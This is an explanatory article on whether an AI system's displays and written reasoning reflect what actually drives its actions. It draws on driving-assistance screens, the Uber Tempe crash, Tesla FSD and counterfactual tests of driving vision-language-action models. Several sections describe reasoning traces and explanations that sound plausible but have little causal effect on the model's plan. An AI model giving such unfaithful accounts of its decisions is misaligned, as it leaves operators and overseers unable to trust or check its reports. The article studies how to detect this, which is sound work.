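# Whether displays of an AI system's internal state reflect what drives its actions

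## What it means for a display to be faithful

A display is anything shown to a user or operator as an account of what an AI or automated system perceives, believes, intends or is doing. For example, a driver-assistance system draws nearby traffic on the car's screen, a cockpit panel names the autopilot's current mode, and a chatbot prints reasoning above its answer. The operator is the person who supervises or uses the system and may have to intervene. Operators usually cannot see the information that drives the system's actions, so they have to assume that the display matches it, which is not always true.

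The classic case is older than modern AI. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened as designed to let off pressure, then stuck open. According to the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an indicator lamp on the control panel showed that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while the reactor lost cooling water through it. The lamp worked perfectly, but its designers had wired it to show the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

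### Three links that can fail

An AI system adds another layer, called a representation, between the world and the panel. This is information inside the system, such as a list of detected objects or a pattern of activity in a neural network. A readout makes some of that information visible to a person. The control path, the chain of computation that produces the action, may or may not use the information shown.

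This gives three links to check: whether the system's representation matches the world, whether the display matches the representation, and whether the displayed fact affects what the system does. At Three Mile Island, the lamp correctly showed the command sent to the valve, but the valve's position no longer matched that command. Displays of AI systems can have a less familiar fault, in which they show something true about the world that has no effect on what the system does.

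Take an imaginary warehouse robot whose screen draws any person standing in the aisle ahead.

| In the aisle | On the screen | Do the brakes depend on the drawn detection? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | Yes | Stops |
| A person | A person | No | May stop or drive on |
| Nobody | A person | Yes | Stops for nothing |
| Nobody | A person | No | May stop or drive on |

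An inspector who compares the screen with the aisle will find no fault when it shows a person who is really there, whether or not the brakes depend on that detection. If the robot stops because it detects a person who isn't there, a screen showing that person is wrong about the aisle but still tells the operator why the robot stopped.

A fact has availability if someone can recover it from the system's representation, and authority to the extent that changing it alone changes the action. Neuroscientists have long made this distinction. The review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, it is in a format that later stages could use, and later stages actually use it. For example, a rat in a maze may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls,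 in a usable format, that doesn't affect where it turns. Availability also depends on the decoder. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder can extract it.

Some philosophers use the word "representation" only for information that a system uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses one such account, by Harding, which requires that activity in a network carry information the system uses for its task. A looser sense, which requires only that the activity carry the information, is more convenient for judging displays because it leaves open whether the system uses it.

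### Where a display gets its content

Designers have five ways of filling a display, and they differ in how close they bring the operator to the control path.

The simplest approach is to feed the screen and the controller the same data. In a traditional self-driving system, one module detects objects and passes a list of them to the route planner, and the screen can draw from that list. The planner then has access to every displayed object, unless it receives a filtered copy of the list, but it may still ignore some of them. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) note in *PARA-Drive* that thresholds and filters between modules lose information.

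Another way to produce a display is to attach an extra output to a shared network. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes networks that compute driving commands and, from the same intermediate features, the positions and speeds of other objects. The survey suggests that such outputs can help explain mistakes, because if the extra output misses an object, the shared features may lack it, and the driving branch may have failed for the same reason. A correct extra output shows that the shared features contained the information, but not whether the driving branch used it.

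In the design by Weng and colleagues, the planner does not use the outputs that can be displayed to the user. The modules for mapping, predicting motion and predicting which ground will be occupied all branch off one overhead feature map, and so does the planner. After training, an engineer can switch the other modules off, or run them at a reduced rate for purposes such as user display, and the planner still works. The modules matter during training, however, because they help shape the features the planner uses. When the researchers left occupancy prediction out of a version whose planner used only the shared features, the average collision rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64 percent.

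A designer can also run a separate network on the same sensors, purely to produce the display. Even its intermediate features then differ from those the AI system uses to act. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise driving explanations written by a language generator without access to the driving system's intermediate outputs, for merely justifying the car's behaviour. They instead feed those outputs to the generator. This brings the text closer to the system's representation, but does not by itself give the text a role in controlling the car.

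Other systems write their own account. A language model generates a reasoning trace, the text that comes before its answer or action, and a second model may shorten or rewrite it into a reasoning summary for the user. The trace's position before the answer is weak evidence that it caused the answer. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave driving models contradictory rationales for the same scene, from emergency braking to hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the models had camera images or a record of the car's recent motion.

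A researcher can read a network's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from that activity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies the main weakness as the disconnect between the probe and the original model. The probe's accuracy measures what the activity contains, which the model may not use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) notes that, under some conditions, probes score above chance even on meaningless noise. Newer readouts produce sentences instead of labels, and a second network tries to rebuild the original activity from the sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a sentence can be sufficient for rebuilding a state and still be false about what the state does.

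Whatever the content's source, drawing it on the screen can distort an accurate readout. A confidence threshold hides every object that falls below it, including one for which the controller is already slowing. Smoothing steadies a flickering detection and so hides the system's uncertainty. Delay can make the picture out of date, since on a screen that refreshes twice a second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second may have moved 7.5 metres since the last picture. And if the software has icons only for cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, it must show a horse-drawn cart as one of those or leave it out.

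### Why a display can agree with the action for months

Most of these arrangements reduce to one of two cause-and-effect diagrams.

```
Displayed fact on the control path

   sensors ---> fact ---> action
                 |
                 +------> display


Displayed fact beside the control path

   sensors ---> shared features ---> action
                 |
                 +---> fact ---> display
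```

In both diagrams, the display and the action agree in ordinary use, but in the lower one they agree only because they have a common cause. Suppose the warehouse robot's screen detects people by their shape, while training has left its brakes responding to high-visibility vests. Every employee wears a vest, so in ten thousand logged encounters the screen shows a person and the robot stops. Then a visitor walks in without a vest, and the screen shows the visitor correctly, but the robot keeps going. The ten thousand encounters were poor evidence that the display reflected what drove the braking, because everyone in them wore a vest. Fewer but more varied encounters would have been better evidence.

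*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case with a similar structure. The researchers studied four robot-control models, two of them vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and produce physical actions. Training data for such robots often pairs a scene with a single task, so a robot can succeed by recognising the scene and largely ignoring the instruction. On a simulated object-handling benchmark, the four models completed between 98.2 and 100 percent of tasks under the usual instructions. The researchers then changed only the object named in the instruction, choosing another that was visible and within reach. The robots still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and completed the requested task in 0 to 11.5 percent.

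In the two VLAs, probes on the internal activity identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. A display built on such a probe would have named the barbecue sauce while the arm reached for the tomato sauce. Language still affected what the models did. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success at the original task on that benchmark fell for all four models, in one VLA from 98.2 to 64.9 percent. To show that a display is faithful, researchers therefore need to show that the particular fact it displays, here the object's identity, influences the action, and not only that the instruction as a whole does. Why the object's identity has so little influence remains unclear, because the attention patterns the researchers measured do not settle the cause.

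A version of the same diagram applies to text explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the decision as Y = f(X, U_Y) and the explanation as Z = g(X, Y, U_Z), where X is the prompt and the U terms stand for hidden factors such as tendencies left by training. A hidden bias can determine the decision while the explanation cites reasonable-sounding features of the prompt. An investigator can expose this by making a known edit to the prompt and comparing whether the decision changes with whether the explanation mentions the edit. Collecting more explanations without such an edit will not expose it.

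### Faithful, plausible, and the test that separates them

The standard terms come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, as when a judge relies on a convincing but wrong account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

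Better performance by users doesn't prove that a display is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

A display is faithful if it reports information that drives the system's action. To test this, an evaluator can choose a fact that the display shows, change only that fact in the situation, and run the system again. If the action changes as an operator would expect from the new fact, the display is faithful on that point. If the action stays the same although the fact ought to matter, the display is showing information that doesn't drive the action.

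An investigator can compare two test cases that are identical except for one fact, as Jiang and colleagues did with their instructions, or change the network's internal activity directly. If h is the internal activity and w is the direction (scaled to length one) along which a probe finds the property, then h − (w·h)w is the same activity with that component removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, describes both this removal test and activation patching, in which the researcher copies the component from a run on a different input. Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the behaviour, and patching tests whether it is sufficient.

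To test a written reason, the investigator edits it and lets the model plan again. Any rewording may change the plan a little, so *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) subtracts the shift caused by a paraphrase from the shift caused by a changed reason, and counts only the remainder as the effect of the reason.

Such tests have overturned conclusions drawn from probes. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could accurately read the count from some late-layer activity, even though patching that activity no longer affected the answer. Patching middle-layer activity flipped the answer, but probes recovered little of the count from it.

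It is hard to change one thing without changing anything else. Erasing a pedestrian from an image also means erasing the shadow, and removing one direction from a network's activity can take correlated information with it. A null result can also mislead, since a system with two copies of a fact may act on the second when an investigator alters the first. Moreover, a test covers only the situations it includes. Any readable explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness graded by model, task and region of the input.

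How to grade faithfulness remains unsettled. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, states that there is no consensus definition. It requires that the reasoning be consistent with the answer and that altering the reasoning have an effect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that anyone who picks a criterion should justify it, and that the justification depends partly on what the explanation is for and what the rules require it to disclose. Its worked example is a notice telling a loan applicant why they were refused.

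A display's purpose also determines how much it has to show. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) judge a display only against a specified task and the operator's understanding of the machine. In one of their examples, a small machine always reaches the same end state, but its route depends on a condition the operator cannot see. If the task is only to reach the end state, the display can omit the condition. If the task requires a particular route, the operator has to know the condition before pressing the button, and a display that omits it is inadequate even if everything it shows is faithful.

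## Pictures of what a self-driving car perceives

Many cars with driver assistance draw the surrounding traffic on a screen. In *Elon Musk*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tesla's chief executive said the display serves as a "health check on the vehicle's perception of reality". The car's software combined input from cameras, radar and other sensors into what Musk called vector space, a set of objects such as lane lines, traffic lights and other cars, each with properties. It drew those objects on the screen. By comparing the screen with the road, a driver could check that the car had registered the lorry in front.

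Even then, customers saw a simplified picture. When the interviewer asked about showing the system's uncertainty, Musk replied that he watched two debugging views in his own car, one with boxes and labels over the camera image and one of the vector space. He said most people would not understand them. According to Electrek, he later described the display planned for version 9 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, as the "true mind's eye of the neural net" because it would show the probability distribution of objects.

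### From a list of objects to a single network

As with the warehouse robot, comparing the screen with the road does not test whether a drawn object affects the driving. This mattered less in 2019, when the planner was usually hand-written code that used the same list of objects as the screen. An engineer could look up the rule that made the car brake for a displayed object. Tesla kept explicit control code through version 11. InsideEVs reported that during a demonstration of version 12, Musk contrasted the new software with version 11's more than 300,000 lines of control code, some of them written for roundabouts.

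Version 12 was an end-to-end driving model, a single trained network with no hand-written stages between input and output. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the design in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). The network takes in raw video and produces the next steering and acceleration commands, and it no longer explicitly detects vehicles or road boundaries. One reason he gave was that the interface between perception and planning loses information, including how uncertain the perception was. Another was that good driving depends on judgements that are very hard to write as code. In one of his examples, a car crosses into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A programmer would have to assign numbers to how bad it is to drive through the puddle and how bad it is to enter the oncoming lane, and the right numbers would differ from road to road.

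The change removed the list that the screen and the planner had shared, although the network can still produce one. Engineers can prompt the network to predict which space is occupied and where other vehicles and road boundaries are, or to give a reason for a decision, and they use these outputs for debugging. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy called them auxiliary. He said that only the control actions matter in the car, though the other outputs can help the network predict the right actions.

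In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he described a larger role for them, comparing them to reasoning traces that help produce the correct action. If a car parks too close to a white car, for instance, engineers can check the network's three-dimensional reconstruction to see whether the geometry was wrong.

This is the strongest argument that a picture stays informative after the move to end-to-end driving, and part of it is well founded. As described earlier, Weng and colleagues found that leaving out one such output during training more than tripled their planner's collision rate. But an output can improve a network during training without showing why the car made a particular stop. A correct reconstruction, like any other correct extra output, also doesn't show what caused a bad manoeuvre.

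Like Tesla, the robotaxi company Waymo runs its commercial fleet on a foundation model with end-to-end training, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. An earlier Waymo research model, EMMA, used camera data to produce planned paths and perceived objects as separate outputs.

### What Tesla has disclosed about its current screen

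Tesla says on the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that highlighted objects on the screen represent priorities the system "is actively controlling for". Tesla is therefore claiming that the system perceives those objects and, in the terms used here, that they have authority over the driving. Tesla also notes that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of everything the system takes into account, and that the system uses camera data the picture may leave out.

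The note warns drivers that the screen may not show everything that affects the driving. It does not mention objects that appear on the screen but have no effect on the driving. The page also does not explain how the software picks the objects to highlight. A hand-written planner can export the object it is braking for, but an end-to-end network has no explicit entry for that object, so an additional readout has to infer it.

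Tesla changed the picture in November 2026, when it began sending version 15 to early-access customers. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes the new display, Reality View, which recreates the street in real time, lets the driver swing a virtual camera around the car, and marks the car's planned turns with a floating arrow. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *把“GTA”搬进汽车！特斯拉推送FSD v15* (2026), quotes Musk as saying that AI generates the video live, without a game engine, on half of one accelerator in the car's computer. A driver can tap a point in the picture to send the car there.

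The outlet adds that the end-to-end driving model generates the picture while it outputs driving commands, but this is the outlet's description, not Musk's. His remarks are equally consistent with a picture drawn from the driving network's internal features and one produced by a separate network using the same cameras. Tesla has therefore not disclosed how its current picture is linked to the car's driving.

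Realistic displays have a problem that the older grey blocks did not. A virtual camera behind the car has a view of surfaces that none of the car's real cameras can see, so a network has to fill them in. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy showed that ordinary 3D reconstructions made from a car's cameras break down when the viewpoint moves away from the car's path, while Tesla's learned version keeps much of its structure. The learned version is more useful for debugging, but a viewer cannot tell which parts the cameras saw and which the network estimated.

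### Six seconds in Tempe

The picture and the driving can still disagree in a modular system with an explicit object list. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what the software recorded and did. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second.

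| Seconds before impact | Classified the woman as | Predicted path | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary, outside the car's path | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No response |
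| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns | Made a plan to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Found steering no longer possible and suppressed braking |
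| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |

The system detected the woman more than four seconds before it treated her as an obstacle. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, explains why. The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but stopped using the earlier positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Her movement could have been worked out from the sensor data, but the planner used a prediction that left it out.

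By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had labelled the obstacle a bicycle and correctly predicted that it would be directly in the car's path. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake to its limit only if that could prevent the collision, and by then it could not.

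A screen drawn from the object list would have shown the bicycle ahead throughout that second, with no sign that the software was withholding the brakes. Earlier, the car had slowed for the right turn, from 44.8 mph at 4.2 seconds to 43.2 mph at 1.2 seconds, but anyone watching the objects and the speedometer might have concluded that it was slowing for the woman.

Uber's car had no such screen. Its tablet showed the route and the car's movement. The operator was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Tempe crash is therefore evidence about how a car can detect something without acting on it, but not evidence that a display deceived anyone.

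After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. In the company's own simulation of the crash, with these and other changes, the car classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The engineers could make these specific repairs because the system had kept a named record of each stage's output. A single network keeps no equivalent record of the steps between detecting an obstacle and braking for it, so investigators have to run experiments to find where the failure occurred.

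### Plans that follow the car's own speed

Researchers already suspected that driving networks were using a shortcut. The networks usually receive the car's recent motion along with the camera images, and because a car mostly carries on as it was over the next few seconds, they can predict its path largely from that motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier findings on this shortcut. Zhai and colleagues (2023) showed that the car's own motion was enough to score surprisingly well on open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with the one in a recording, without the plan ever moving the car. Li and colleagues (2024) found that planners' outputs barely changed when the researchers badly corrupted the camera images, but changed a great deal when they altered the car's reported speed.

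Training on recorded driving encourages this habit. A competent driver has usually begun to slow before an obstacle is close, so the speed history already shows the driver's reaction, and a network can score well by continuing the slowdown. This shortcut fails when the car is still moving fast and nobody has reacted yet. The warehouse robot whose brakes responded to high-visibility vests relied on a similar shortcut.

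Neither of the older findings shows whether the network had lost the visual information or had kept it without using it. The difference matters for a display because an attentive driver can notice when an obstacle is missing from the screen, but can't see when a correctly drawn obstacle has little influence on how the car drives.

### Matched scenes with and without an obstacle

Cercola and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these cases. They studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model that writes a reasoning trace and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The path generator uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a plausible trajectory. The researchers did not change the model's weights, and they usually drew six trajectories for each situation.

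Besides the obstacle's availability and authority, they test sufficiency, meaning whether the trajectory generator can produce a safe stop at all. They define authority as

Δ_h(e) = D( q(z(o₁, e)), q(z(o₀, e)) )

Here h is the hazard, o₁ is what the cameras show with the hazard present, and o₀ is the same view without it. The car's recent motion, e, is the same in both cases. The model combines the view and the motion into an internal state z, from which it produces q, a probability distribution over trajectories. D measures how far apart the two distributions are. If Δ is zero, the model plans the same way whether or not the hazard is there.

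In practice the researchers used simpler measures, such as how far the car planned to travel and whether its planned path overlapped the obstacle. They call authority insufficient when the plan moves little compared with its response to another input known to matter, and the car still hits the obstacle. They set no minimum value for Δ, which leaves room for judgement, but a plan that runs into a stationary object is hard to defend under any threshold.

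The formula requires matched pairs of test cases, which the researchers built in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car, then removed it and kept the site, lighting, speed and camera history the same. Across 144 obstacle scenes at six sites, 58.1 percent of the sampled trajectories ran into the space the obstacle occupied. At six other sites with different layouts and appearance, the figure was 65.0 percent.

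To test whether the model's visual features represented the obstacle, a probe was trained on them, and it separated obstacle scenes from empty ones with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen obstacle scene a higher score than a randomly chosen empty one, so this probe would rank about two pairs in a thousand incorrectly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

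Yet the model's planned path entered the obstacle's space in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. Some of those failures were unavoidable. A later experiment showed that a car or lorry 8 metres ahead left too little distance to stop, even when the researchers gave the generator its exact position, and most of the model's trajectories at that range did brake nearly to a halt. At 12 metres, giving the generator the exact position eliminated the intrusions, so the car could have stopped at that distance, but the model had not planned to.

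If a designer had used that probe, with a sensible threshold, to control the car's screen, the screen would have shown almost every obstacle in these scenes and rarely shown one that wasn't there. Other readouts of the same features estimated the obstacle's distance with an average error between 1.2 and 3.3 metres, so the screen could have drawn it in roughly the right place. An inspector comparing the screen with the road would have approved the display. A driver 12 metres from a stopped car would have seen it on the screen and had good reason to expect their own car to brake.

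### What happens when the model can react

Those results come from scoring a single plan against a frozen scene. A real car replans continually, so it might correct a bad plan as it gets closer to the obstacle. The researchers therefore ran closed-loop tests in simulations reconstructed from real drives. In these tests, each plan moves the car, and the model plans again from the resulting scene.

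First, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the car's lane, 40 metres ahead. Across 24 scenes, the rate of frontal collisions rose from about one in four without the vehicle to about four in five with it. Where the model failed, gentle braking of at most 1.4 metres per second squared would have prevented the collision. However, the baseline is noisy because the model collided so often in unedited scenes, and the inserted vehicle may have subtle flaws that affect the network's behaviour.

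The second test avoids both problems. The researchers took 38 scenes in which a vehicle was already driving ahead, and either let it continue or stopped it at a position it had actually occupied. Alpamayo-1.5 never made contact with the vehicle when it continued, but did in 42.1 percent of the runs when it stopped. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, the stopped vehicle made the model slow by about 2 metres per second compared with its matched run, but this was too little to avoid a collision in 13 of them.

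To find out what did control the speed, the researchers took 120 clips of real driving and removed or swapped one input at a time. Removing the car's motion history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve in a second set of clips that NVIDIA had flagged as unusual, with roadworks or dense crowds of pedestrians. Swapping the model's written reasoning had the smallest effect. Blanking the cameras removes every visual fact and gives the network an input unlike ordinary driving, so this comparison ranks the inputs but doesn't measure how any single object affects the plan.

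The gap between motion history and vision mostly disappeared for steering. The same picture could therefore reflect what drives the car's steering but not what drives its speed. For example, the lane markings shown on the screen might well influence where the car steers, while a stopped lorry shown between them has little influence on how fast it goes.

In 273 moments from real recordings with a stationary object ahead, the distance the model planned to cover correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). This is weak evidence that obstacles don't affect the model's plans, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking, so a good driver's plan wouldn't have depended on their distance either.

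### Giving the obstacle control of the brakes

If the generator could not produce a safe stop, improving its link to perception would achieve nothing. Cercola and colleagues tested this by adding a correction while the model was forming each trajectory:

next x = x + Δt · v(x, t; c) − η · ∇E(x; s)

The first two terms on the right are the model's ordinary step, which moves the partly formed trajectory x in the direction v that the network has learned for inputs c and time t in the process. In the last term, which is new, E is a penalty that grows as the trajectory extends beyond a safe stopping point. The researchers calculate that point from a signal s, which gives the obstacle's presence, distance and length. The gradient ∇E points towards a higher penalty, so subtracting it pulls the trajectory back, and η sets how strongly.

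When the signal was the obstacle's exact position, intrusion fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent at the original sites and from 65.0 to 6.0 percent at the new ones. All the remaining failures at the original sites occurred at 8 metres. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The network could already plan a stop, but its own inputs had not triggered one.

This version is useful for diagnosis but drives poorly. The guided car typically stopped 18 metres short of the vehicle ahead. In the recordings with parked cars, its planned distance now correlated with the distance to the object (0.678), so it held back for objects that did not require braking. The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately made the correction conservative and left it on permanently, because they only wanted to know whether safe braking was possible.

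A usable version has to detect when an obstacle is present and locate it, so the researchers replaced the exact position with estimates read from the model's visual features. A simple readout, which averaged away much of the spatial detail, cut intrusion at the new sites from 65.0 to 28.6 percent. A readout that kept the layout of the image cut it to 11.7 percent, with no measurable loss of progress on empty roads. The calculation added 3.8 milliseconds to a planning cycle of 2.3 seconds.

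This second version is more interesting for displays because the readout that could draw an obstacle on the screen also restrains the car, so the displayed information now affects how the car drives. A false detection would cause needless braking, but the screen would at least show the driver why. Designers could get much the same benefit from any readout they are willing to let influence the driving. If they were reluctant to let a readout do this, that would be useful evidence about how far to trust the picture.

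The readouts are not yet reliable enough for that role. The one trained in CARLA could no longer tell obstacle runs from their matched controls when the researchers applied it to the reconstructed real scenes. Retraining it on the new images restored detection, but it distinguished a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one, so a correction built on it would brake for ordinary traffic. Because the original readout failed on the new scenes, the AUC of 0.998 applies only to one simulator's images and would not carry over to a screen in a real car.

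### How far the finding reaches

Every obstacle in these experiments was synthetic or repositioned, and the researchers ran the full set of tests on only one model. The percentages measure how Alpamayo-1.5 responds to a designed situation, not how often cars using it would crash. That situation is rare on real roads because human drivers avoid it. The nuScenes dataset, a widely used collection of driving recordings, contains only a handful of frames that meet the researchers' strict criteria for a car still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. This rarity limits the practical risk, but it also makes a good average score on recorded driving weak evidence that a model lacks this fault.

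Two other driving models gave mixed results. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12 percent of cases both with and without an obstacle, although it often described the stopped vehicle. Changing its speed input changed how often it braked. VaVAM plans from video without an explicit speed input, so it helps test whether that input causes the problem. Its planned paths overlapped obstacles much less often than Alpamayo-1.5's, but in closed-loop runs the two collided in the same scenes at the same rate, and VaVAM left the drivable surface in most of them. Removing the speed input is evidently not enough to prevent collisions. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a common cause.

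Tesla's demonstrations suggest the opposite. In one that Elluswamy showed in 2025, a car ahead begins to spin on a motorway, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back. In another, from his 2026 talk, a driverless taxi swerves around cyclists who have fallen into its path. A network that only continued the car's recent motion would not brake or swerve in these situations. However, Tesla chose these clips, and although they show that something in the video changed the car's action, they do not identify what it was. A network that responds well to sudden movement could still respond poorly to a stationary lorry.

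Tesla appears to have the means to test whether the vehicles drawn on the customer's screen are the ones the car responds to. Elluswamy also described a simulator that generates all eight camera views from a recorded drive and can alter a single vehicle, making it cut across the car's path while the rest of the scene stays the same. Tesla uses it to test the driving. If engineers recorded the customer's screen during the same runs, they could compare how the picture and the driving change between the original scene and the altered one.

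## Reasons that driving models give in words

A driver who sees only a picture of the road has to work out why the car is slowing. Some driving VLAs write out a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian". In Alpamayo-1.5, the NVIDIA model from the obstacle experiments, a network with 8.2 billion parameters takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the reason. A second network with 2.3 billion parameters, called the action expert, then uses the first network's internal activity for both the images and the reason to produce 64 points for the car to pass through over the next 6.4 seconds.

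The action expert receives the sentence, so the sentence can influence the path. But it also receives the image features directly, so it could plan the same path whatever the sentence says.

Makers of driving models present a model's written reasoning as the explanation of its path. NVIDIA claims on its web page *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* that Alpamayo-1.5 "explicitly explains spatial driving decisions to developers" and that this improves safety auditing. Its example is a sentence about nudging left to keep clear of construction cones. The paper *ORION* (2025), which introduced another vision-language-action driving model, cites scenes in which the planned path followed the written instruction as evidence that the model is interpretable. But other NVIDIA researchers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues, warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*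 (2026) that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action.

### Editing the stated reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues gave four models edited versions of their reasons and compared the resulting paths. Two of the models were Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1. The third, AutoVLA, writes its reasoning and then its path as a single sequence. The fourth, ORION, answers questions about the scene and condenses the result into an internal planning signal.

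The researchers kept the images, motion history and random seed the same and changed only the text. They used five edits:

- **Negate:** a fixed template contradicts the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes proceeding at the current speed because the path is clear.
- **Swap:** a decision from another scene replaces the original one.
- **Rewrite:** a language model changes the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
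- **Delete:** the text disappears.
- **Filler:** meaningless dots replace the text at the same length.

From each edit's effect they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, as described earlier. For scene s and edit T, they calculated

d_T(s) = D( a_T(s), a_self(s) )

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

a_self is the path the model plans from its unedited reason, a_T is the path it plans after the edit, and D is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. Δ is the remaining effect, attributed to the change in meaning.

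Suppose Alpamayo-1.5 plans to stop for a pedestrian. In this invented example, paraphrasing its stated reason moves the points of its path by 0.15 metres on average, and negating the reason moves them by 0.75 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is then 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 metres, which matches the average the researchers measured for this model. When they blanked all the cameras, the path moved by 3.28 metres on average, so changing the meaning had about 18 percent of the effect of removing all vision.

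The table gives each edit's effect minus the paraphrase's effect, as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the same model's cameras. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are sets of real driving recordings.

| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Shift with cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 2.58 m |
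| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 3.28 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, replacing the reason with dots moved the path more than reversing its meaning did. Their paths depend much more on the presence of a reason than on its meaning. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to rewriting the reason and only weakly to the other changes of meaning.

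Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model to respond substantially to all three changes of meaning. Yet deleting its reason moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it. The most likely explanation is that, in ordinary driving, the reason mostly repeats information that the action expert already gets from the images and the car's motion. The action expert would therefore not need the reason, although a contradictory one still shifts the path.

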